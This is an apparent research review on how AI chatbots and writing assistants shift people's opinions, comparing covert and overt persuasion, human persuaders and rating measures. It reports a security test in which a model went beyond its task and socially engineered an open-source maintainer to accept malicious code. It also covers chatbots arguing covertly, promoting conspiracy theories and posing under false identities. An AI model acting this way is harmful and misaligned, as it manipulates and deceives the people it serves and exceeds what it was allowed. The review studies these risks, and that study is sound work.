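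Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team expected an effect because older psychology research had shown that changing what people write can change what they think. She named three ways this might happen. Under cognitive dissonance, people adjust the opinion they report to match what they wrote. Under self-perception, they work out what they believe by looking at their own text, much as a stranger would. Under biased scanning, writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and people are still thinking of them when they answer the survey. The main rival explanation is simply that the suggestions contained arguments people had not considered, and that reading them was enough to change their opinions.

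People who only read a list of the AI's arguments shifted their opinions less, which counts against the rival explanation. But this does not prove that writing made the difference. Autocomplete also presents an argument when the user is looking for one and fits it to the sentence she has begun. A list read in advance does neither, and people may skim it.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. The writers had often not finished forming their own ideas when a suggestion appeared, so they judged the suggestion and then built on it, while feeling fully in control. In the logs of 1,291 sessions, people who saw suggestions on a subject were much more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly. This fits self-persuasion, but an assistant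 also bases its suggestions on what the user has already typed, so someone who was already going to write about mental health will see more suggestions about it.

In the 2026 testing experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of people who accepted no suggested words. This is the best evidence against a simple version of self-persuasion, in which people persuade themselves by inserting the AI's sentences. Those who accepted nothing were not a random group, but in the 2023 experiment people who disagreed with the assistant tended to accept less. If that was also true in 2026, they began further from the AI's position than the average participant, which makes their shift more striking. They may still have made the suggested arguments in their own words, as the writers in Bhat and colleagues' interviews did.

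Self-perception does not easily explain why the warnings failed. Someone who knows that the assistant was biased has another explanation for what she wrote, so she should rely less on the text as a guide to her beliefs. Biased scanning explains the failure better, because a warning does not remove an argument from memory.

Jakesch and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence, but neither is strong. The assistant had a large influence on people who accepted many of its suggestions, and they take this as support for influence through behaviour. But people who already agreed with the assistant also accepted more suggestions. They also point out that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. But the assistant helped to write the posts, so people's opinions may have developed differently.

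An experiment could separate the effects of writing and reading by pairing participants. One person in each pair would write a post with the assistant, while the other watched the post and suggestions appear on screen. If both people's opinions shifted equally, that would suggest that writing isn't necessary for the effect. The evidence so far indicates that suggestions influence which arguments people consider while deciding what to say, and that this can change their opinions whether or not they use the suggested words.

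### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

People may change their opinions because they have learned something relevant, so a change of opinion is not necessarily a sign of manipulation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging whether a chatbot's influence is acceptable by comparing it with the effect of deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the policy questions again. If talking with a chatbot shifts people's opinions in the same direction as the polls did, the researchers regard this as initial evidence that its influence is benign.

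Researchers took 65 proposals on 12 policy topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics concerned US politics, such as taxes, energy and voting rules, and half concerned how chatbots should behave. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States to one topic and one of six language models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The models had no instructions to persuade, and they shifted opinions less than chatbots with such instructions did in other research.

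For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the poll. The two were positively related, both for US politics (*p* = .02) and for chatbots (*p* = .01). They were not significantly related among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have mattered, not just using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects on opinions, even though users rated some as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others.

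The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03). Opinions as a whole became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although not significantly more than in the travel group (*p* = .07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do.

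The standard rests on the assumption that deliberative polls are a fair way to change minds. The researchers acknowledge that no choice of briefing materials is free of bias, that the ideal behind such polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and that all their data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and opinions about chatbots may be changing even faster.

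A more serious problem is that the comparison covers only results, while the argument for deliberative polls concerns the process, in which people hear from opponents and experts. A chatbot could produce the same average shift in opinion by flattering its users, or by presenting only one side if the deliberators happened to have moved towards that side.

The comparison also gives little information about how strongly a model influences people. Suppose that deliberation raised support for three proposals by 1, 0.5 and 0 points. A model that raised it by 2, 1 and 0 points would correlate perfectly with the poll, even though it moved people twice as far as deliberation did. So would a model that raised it by 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, even though it raised support for every proposal by half a point more than deliberation did, including the one on which deliberation had no effect.

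A model can also depart from the poll for a good reason, such as giving users an important fact that the deliberators never heard. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise against training models to match the polls. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and treating a difference as especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model.

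## Chatbots told to persuade, in survey experiments and in everyday use

The language models that Hewitt and colleagues compared with deliberative polls had no instructions to persuade anyone. In many other experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for one side in plain text. These trials have thousands of participants and proper control groups, so they give a good estimate of how far arguments move opinions without a face or a voice. They have also started a dispute, because the effects are large when researchers assign people to a persuasive conversation, but an eight-week trial of ordinary chatbot use found almost no effect.

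### One message or a conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on controversial topics in schools. OpenAI's GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- **Generic message:** a single text with the strongest arguments the model could find.
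- **Tailored message:** a single text adapted to the person's politics and background, such as age, religion and income.
- **Direct persuasion:** a conversation of six turns in which the model argued its case and answered replies.
- **Motivational interview:** a conversation of six turns in which the model offered no arguments and asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing, as some counsellors do.

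Participants answered three questions about the policy before and after. Compared with the control groups, opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on the scale, or about a fifth of one step on a single seven-point question. Willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the model's position rose by a similar amount. The motivational interview had the weakest and least consistent effects, and it did not significantly shift opinions on immigration.

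Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly improved on the generic message. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that both would, partly because the elaboration likelihood model implies that a conversation should make people think harder about the arguments. They also found that the language model's core arguments were much the same in every version. The experiment therefore compared different ways of delivering roughly the same arguments.

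A larger British trial seems to contradict this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further on a 100-point scale than a static message did. That is 41 per cent further, which implies that the message moved opinions by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. With GPT-4.5, the conversation moved opinions 52 per cent further than the message.

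The two results can be reconciled. A gain of 41 to 52 per cent on an effect of 3 points is only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues say they could not reliably detect differences of 1 to 1.5 points. Their conversations also lasted a few minutes at most and probably added few new arguments. If conversation helps mainly because it leaves room for more arguments, it should help less when the arguments stay the same.

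### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Whether an effect of a few points is large depends on what other sources of persuasion could achieve. Hölbling and colleagues compared language models with human persuaders and found almost no difference in persuasiveness on average (*g* = 0.02, *p* = .53). People did about as well as the models, which does not mean that the models failed to persuade.

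The twelve results behind the average differ widely. About 76 per cent of the variation among them reflects real differences between the studies (a share called *I*²), and chance accounts for the rest. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by the model, the topic and whether people could reply. None of the three was significant alone, but together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies. That figure deserves little weight, because sorting twelve results by three features leaves only one or two in many of the combinations, and almost any pattern will then fit well. One study also supplied 8,411 of the 17,422 participants, and the twelve results cover different kinds of outcome.

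The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the models ranged from GPT-3 to Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Newer models do better against at least one kind of human persuasion, the short campaign video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. In the first of its two experiments, participants either talked with a chatbot or watched something unrelated to politics. For the issue of immigration, a third group watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment added to the share of people who took the persuader's side.

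| Persuader | In-state college tuition for illegal immigrants (for) | Minimum wage of $15 (against) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

A fault left the screen blank for people who should have watched the video on the minimum wage, so Chen and colleagues took the minimum wage figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The immigration figure is more reliable because it comes from random assignment within the same experiment. Even so, it compares two products that differ in several ways, much as the climate trial with the talking whale did. The median conversation had seven turns, and the chatbot wrote 614 words, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute video. A campaign can conclude that a chatbot persuades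 better than an advertisement once someone is paying attention to it, but not that the model argues better than the people who made the video.

These numbers are also much larger than those of Argyle and colleagues, partly because they measure how many people came over to the persuader's side rather than how far opinions moved on a scale. The topic also matters. Smithsonian magazine describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which a chatbot spent about six minutes arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over two towards Trump. Voters had known both candidates for years, but few people have thought much about college tuition for immigrants.

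Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but the models differed less from one another than from the videos. An instruction to rely on information, which had worked best in the British trial, did not make the models more persuasive overall. In the first experiment, it changed the effect of Claude, Gemini and Grok by less than two points and reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7.

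### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test of a chatbot's persuasiveness is to compare it with skilled human persuaders who have prepared and will earn money if they succeed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the three experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then talked by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Members of the control group chatted with GPT-4o about something that had nothing to do with politics. The human persuaders were:

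- 132 ordinary people recruited online
- 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament that had begun with 1,154 people
- 56 debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions
- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them

The debaters chose the topics by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary recruits could win up to £1,000.

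| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI thus moved opinions by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none was reliably above the AI average.

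Text alone can therefore shift opinions a good deal. The text chatbot in the climate trial changed neither choices nor attitudes, but it may have argued weakly or had too little time.

The experiment favoured the AI in one respect. Canvassers normally work in person, where they can smile, pause and notice that someone is losing interest, but here they had to type. The result shows that AI is more persuasive than experts in a text chat, but not whether it would be more persuasive than experts working in person.

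### Is it the amount of information?

The AI wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the AI's lead and tested the idea in two ways.

The researchers first gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their past conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they were not significantly more persuasive (a gain of 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5).

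The researchers then slowed the AI down, limiting it to about 50 words per message and making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Because people were randomly assigned to the slow version, this is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available. People who talked to the slow version rated its arguments weaker and felt they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that rating fell only about half as much.

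It is less certain that the number of facts causes the persuasion. The slow AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, but it also wrote less overall and took longer to reply. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, but nobody randomly assigned the number of claims.

The coached debaters are a partial exception. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies about four and a half claims afterwards. They made well under half as many claims as the slow AI but moved opinions just as far. Either they chose their claims better, or something other than claims also helped them.

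In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory was much less effective when researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not detectably weaken its effect. Facts may have diminishing returns, with the first few mattering more than later additions.

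Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people could hardly tell when their conversation partner made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participants, 3,996 Americans, were unsure about. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing the models to give only accurate information greatly weakened their case for the conspiracies, presumably because little of that case is accurate.

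The evidence on quantity has mixed implications for embodied agents. People listen more slowly than they read, as BEA's users did, so a character that speaks its arguments delivers fewer in the same time. Its face and voice would have to make each argument more persuasive for it to match a fast chatbot. A comparison would therefore favour text if everyone got the same amount of time, but not if everyone got the same number of arguments.

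### Donations, and what remains after months

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus they received for taking part. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher than with canvassers.

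This is better evidence than a stated intention, because participants gave up real money. But the money was a small windfall they had received minutes earlier, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade someone to donate part of their salary every month.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes another experiment with real money, a lottery for £97 in which participants decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of adviser changed what people gave. With roughly 140 people per group, the experiment could reliably have detected an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The fundraising AI's effect was about half of one, so sample size probably doesn't explain the different results.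 More likely, an adviser helping someone decide has less influence on the result than a fundraiser seeking a particular answer.

Researchers cannot simply infer people's behaviour from their opinions. Experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both actions and opinions. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the two effects can be unrelated, and that information-dense conversations, which are effective at changing opinions, are less effective at prompting political action.

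Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 British trial, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

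Although only 1.9 points remained, a demand effect is unlikely to last most of a year, so at least part of the original shift was a real change of mind.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a topic that someone else had chosen. Most people who open a chatbot want help with an email or a recipe. Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the comparison of frontier models, tested what happens when the persuasion has to wait for an opportunity. In the preregistered experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), he randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

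1. **Covert persuasion:** participants used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view they had held at the start, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them.
2. **Ordinary chatbot:** participants used the same kind of chatbot without the hidden instructions.
3. **Ordinary chatbot, then overt persuasion:** participants used the ordinary chatbot and afterwards had one conversation in which it openly tried to change their mind.

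The group with only the ordinary chatbot provides the baseline for both kinds of persuasion.

| | Shift in attitude (SD) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

One overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguing. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on each effect was at most about 0.09 SD. The covert effect could therefore be zero or as large as 0.12 SD, a third of the overt effect.

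The laboratory study of gestures by BEA, an embodied agent, would probably have missed an effect as large as that of the overt conversation, 0.36 SD. The researchers could expect to detect a benefit from gestures only if adding them to neutral arguments increased persuasion by more than a whole persuasive conversation does compared with no arguments.

### How much of the gap is exposure?

The covert figure is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never mentioned the policy and so never received an argument about it. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, then

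covert average = share of people with whom the topic came up × average effect on those people

Readers cannot tell from the two published effects how often the topic came up, and the interpretation of the experiment depends on it. The table lists four possibilities. Its last column shows how much of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 would disappear if the topic had come up with everyone and had the same effect on each person.

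| Share with whom the topic came up | Effect on those people (SD) | Part of the gap due to lack of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.34 | 94% |
| 25% | 0.14 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.07 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.03 | None |

Covert arguments in the first row are almost as persuasive as overt ones but reach few users, while those in the last row reach everyone and persuade hardly anyone. Kalla's explanation, that chatbots "cannot force users into overt persuasion", concerns exposure in a broader sense. Even when the policy came up, a user who had asked about a tax form probably received a remark or two about it and moved on, whereas the overt conversation was entirely about the policy.

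Timing may also have widened the gap. The overt conversation took place after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of an argument made in the second week. If the overt effect faded as quickly as effects did in the 2025 British trial, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month, which is still four times the covert effect. Fading therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

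Secrecy itself is unlikely to have weakened the arguments, since neither of two experiments on disclosure suggests that people resist more when they do not know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, although the interval includes a loss of up to 6 points. The biased autocomplete that Jakesch and colleagues tested was also covert, and it shifted opinions by about 0.2 SD. Its users were already writing about the topic, so all of them were exposed to it.

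The most plausible reason for the small effect is therefore that users had too few relevant conversations with the chatbot, though fading probably contributed too. To measure how much the lack of conversation mattered, researchers could compare people in the covert group who raised the policy with people in the ordinary group who raised it. Comparing covert users who raised the policy with those who never did would be misleading, because people who bring up economic policy with a chatbot probably hold firmer views about it.

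### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. The best argument for this is that influence depends on reach as well as skill, and survey experiments secure reach by paying people to stay. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. PsyPost reports the same point from an earlier study by Chen and others, which examined how hard it is to get voters to engage with political chatbots at all. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, and describe 15 minutes of sustained text conversation as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

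Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" and looks for effects outside them. Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text with voters, a practice that CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes as a way of hearing from more people and sometimes of persuading them. One campaign told CBS, according to Tadepalli, that 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied. Suppose that every one of them then changed as much as Chen and colleagues' participants did on immigration:

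0.017 × 20 percentage points ≈ 0.3 percentage points

That is about 340 new supporters of a policy for every 100,000 voters texted, and most of the effect would soon fade. It could matter in a very close race, but it is far smaller than the 20 points found in the experiment.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an election has no control group, so the results can't show whether Republicans would have done worse without the advertisements. Turnout or the economy, for example, could have affected the result more than the advertisements did. Most of the money also paid for finished advertisements, which, unlike a chatbot, cannot answer a voter's objections.

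Researchers who take the risk more seriously can accept all of this. Their strongest point is that the field trial tested one route to influence, and others don't depend on a topic coming up by chance. People sometimes seek out the conversation, for instance when they ask a chatbot how to vote. In other cases the persuader joins an argument already in progress. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online forum over four months. The accounts guessed users' age, gender and politics from their past posts, and some falsely claimed professional authority or personal trauma.

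The average effect on opinion is also the wrong measure for some harms. A swindler who writes to 10,000 people needs only a few to believe him. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a security test in which a model went beyond its task and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Persuading that one person would have been enough. The paper also lists extremist recruitment and false identities for job applications among recent uses of AI.

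Sceptics reply that these examples show only attempts at influence. The institute itself says such cases do not show how effective the influence was, and an analysis of what covert accounts wrote cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind. Tadepalli notes that in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that lies about who it is may be dangerous even if it is not good at arguing, and experiments on policy opinions provide little evidence of how dangerous it is.

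People who are more worried about chatbot persuasion can better answer the objection about reach by pointing to cost. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and others that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of getting people's attention, so the difficulty of reaching them does not by itself make chatbots a bad investment. It implies that chatbots would make campaigning somewhat cheaper, not that they would transform it, and it still relies on experiments for the effect of each conversation.

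On politics, the sceptics seem to me closer to the truth about outside campaigns than about the companies that run chatbots.

If a texting campaign reached 1.7 per cent of its targets and had the full effect of Kalla's overt conversation (0.36 SD) on each of them, it would shift the average opinion by 0.017 × 0.36, or about 0.006 SD. The covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD, if it is real, is more than five times as large, because its users had already chosen to come back for eight weeks. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so it did not push the whole group in one direction. A company could push all its users towards one side without having to pay for their attention.

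## Whether ratings of arguments predict changes of opinion

In the large chatbot trials, people report their opinions before and after a conversation. Many smaller studies of embodied agents rely mostly on ratings of arguments, which are useful as evidence of persuasion only if they track changes of opinion. BEA's gestures, for example, raised ratings of her arguments by about one point out of five, but they may not make her more likely to change minds. The general question is how often the message people rate as more convincing also changes more minds.

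This question has long mattered to researchers who design health campaigns, because they often choose between draft advertisements by asking people how effective each one seems. They call this rating perceived message effectiveness. A message's actual effectiveness is its measured effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

### How often the better-rated message wins

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which studies had measured both rated and actual persuasiveness. The better-rated message was also the more effective one in 58 per cent of pairs, which did not differ significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the pairs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 66 per cent. Ratings may therefore have some value, but a designer who relied on them would probably choose the weaker message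 at least a third of the time.

Questions about opinions and intentions are much better substitutes for measuring behaviour. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another analysis by O'Keefe, of 317 studies that each compared two messages. The message with the larger effect on attitudes also had the larger effect on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82 per cent). The same was true for intentions in 102 of 109 comparisons (94 per cent).

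These percentages can be converted into correlations across messages. If both measures follow a bell curve, then

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. A share of 82 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, and 58 per cent to one of only 0.25. Even that may flatter the ratings, because O'Keefe found an average rank correlation of −0.05 when he calculated it separately for each of 35 studies.

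However, random error makes ratings look somewhat less accurate than they are. Suppose message A is more persuasive than message B by 0.1 SD, and a study tests each message on 100 people. B would still come out ahead by chance in about a quarter of such studies, so even a perfect rating would seem to be right only 76 per cent of the time. To score 58 per cent against results this noisy, ratings would have to identify the more persuasive message in about 65 per cent of pairs. The figures for attitudes and intentions are probably biased upwards. If they come from the same participants as the data on behaviour, a group that happens to contain more willing people will score higher on all three measures.

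### People and messages

An earlier meta-analysis seems to support ratings much more strongly, but its correlations were among people, not messages. In 2007 James Dillard and colleagues pooled 40 correlations between perceived and actual effectiveness, found an average of .41, and concluded that ratings are valuable for designing campaigns. The correlations show that someone who rates a message highly also tends to score higher on the attitude or intention it promotes. They don't show whether better-rated messages have larger effects.

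An invented example shows how far ratings and changes of opinion can diverge. Four people hear argument A and four others hear argument B. Each person rates the argument from 1 to 7, and the researchers measure how far that person's opinion moves towards it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Listener | Rating of A | Change after A | Rating of B | Change after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least impressed | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
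| Second | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Most impressed | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

The correlation between rating and opinion change is .67 across all eight people and perfect within each group. Yet argument A has the higher average rating and changes opinions less. This could happen if a charming character presented A and everyone who heard it rated it two points higher as a result. Adding the same amount to every rating of A raises its average but doesn't affect the correlation among the people who heard it.

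O'Keefe's objection is therefore mathematical, and a larger or more careful study of individuals would not overcome it. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (2024) describes the mistake as common in communication research. In its example, people who become more absorbed in a story are generally more persuaded by it, but it does not follow that more absorbing stories are more persuasive.

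Ratings and opinions could also correlate across people even if the message had no effect. Someone who already agreed with an argument may rate it highly and report the same favourable opinion afterwards, which raises the correlation between ratings and final opinions without anyone changing their mind. O'Keefe suggests that ratings may also reflect how ready people are to change. A smoker who has already set a date to quit is likely to find an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and is also more likely to quit. A person whose opinion has just changed for some other reason may also judge the argument more favourably in retrospect.

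*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* compares two statistical models using two sets of data on messages that appeal to fear, from 202 and 204 people. In both sets, the model in which ratings lead to persuasion fitted better than the one in which persuasion leads to ratings. However, everything was measured at a single point in time, so readiness to change could still have produced both the ratings and the persuasion. Even if the better-fitting model is right, a designer needs to know why one message has a higher rating than another. A higher rating may not lead to persuasion if it comes from people liking the actor rather than finding the reasoning sound.

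### The defence of ratings

Three replies to O'Keefe's review appeared in the same journal. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to the success of real health campaigns, but a campaign's success doesn't show that the advertisements its designers rejected would have done worse. In the most useful of the three replies, Seth Noar and colleagues pointed out that studies measure perceived effectiveness in different ways. Some researchers ask people to judge the message ("This advertisement is convincing"), while others ask about its effect on the person ("This advertisement makes me want to quit"), which comes close to measuring an intention. If the second kind of question predicts behaviour and the first does not, a review that pools them will underestimate how well the second kind works.

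Noar and colleagues also pooled six studies that followed people after they had seen messages about tobacco. Ratings predicted later intentions to quit (*r* = .26) and attempts or success at quitting (*r* = .20). Quitting could not have caused the high ratings, because the ratings came first, but an existing plan to quit could have led smokers both to rate the messages highly and to quit later.

More recent support comes from a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) cites the trial as evidence against O'Keefe's position, because advertisements against vaping that people perceived as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Random assignment can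 show that seeing the advertisements had an effect, but to answer O'Keefe, researchers would also have to rank several advertisements by average rating and by average effect, and find that the rankings agree. The answer matters for the microtargeting paper itself, because its experiments measured the persuasiveness of Facebook-style advertisements with ratings on a five-point scale, so the "persuasive advantage" in its title is an advantage in ratings.

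A single mismatch between ratings and effects can also be misleading. *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems* (2018) compared a message written for a particular audience with two general ones, in three groups of smokers. One group rated the targeted message higher, but it did not affect their intentions to quit. A second group rated it lower and also had lower intentions to quit after reading it. In the third group, neither ratings nor intentions differed. The study could detect smaller differences in ratings than in intentions, because each participant rated several messages, whereas the test of intentions compared different people. Comparing one person's answers with each other removes much of the noise. The mismatch in the first group therefore does not necessarily mean that ratings failed to predict effects.

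### Two AI experiments in which ratings and persuasion diverge

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching people how language models work protects them from persuasion. Of 274 participants, 141 spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers and chose the responses that would earn a reward. The exercises included examples of how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The other 133 watched a video on the history of AI.

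Each participant then talked with one of three agents based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one helped people book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured". Participants knew no real money would change hands. Fan and colleagues counted participants as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

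| | Video | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, all three agents | 59% | 48% |
| Agent's persuasiveness, all three agents (out of 7) | 4.85 | 5.21 |
| Chose a promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| Hotel agent's persuasiveness (out of 7) | 4.44 | 5.23 |

After adjustment for people's backgrounds, training lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (confidence interval 4 to 65 per cent). Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so the number of people persuaded fell by much less than 42 per cent. Trained participants nevertheless tended to rate the agents as more persuasive, although the difference across all three agents was borderline (*p* = .052). The difference in ratings was clearer for the hotel agent (*p* = .02), but the difference in choices for that agent was not significant.

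As usual, individuals who rated their agent as more persuasive were more likely to have been persuaded. But the group averages for ratings and persuasion differed in opposite directions, as in the invented example. The two groups had different training and met the same kinds of agent, so the result shows that ratings can mislead when researchers compare audiences. It is only indirect evidence about comparisons between messages.

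One possible explanation is that training changed how people understood the question. Someone who has just learned to recognise emotional appeals may call an agent persuasive because she can see it trying to persuade her. Trained users also rated the hotel agent as more truthful and socially responsible, so they may instead have called it persuasive because they had a better opinion of it. Asking users separately whether the agent tried to persuade them and whether it succeeded would help to distinguish these explanations.

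The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues allow a closer comparison of messages because the chatbot was randomly assigned a side. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The table gives results from the first experiment, in which 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

| | Promoting the theory | Debunking it |
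|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| People who moved at least 40 points | 7% | 16% |
| Strength of the arguments (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (out of 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |

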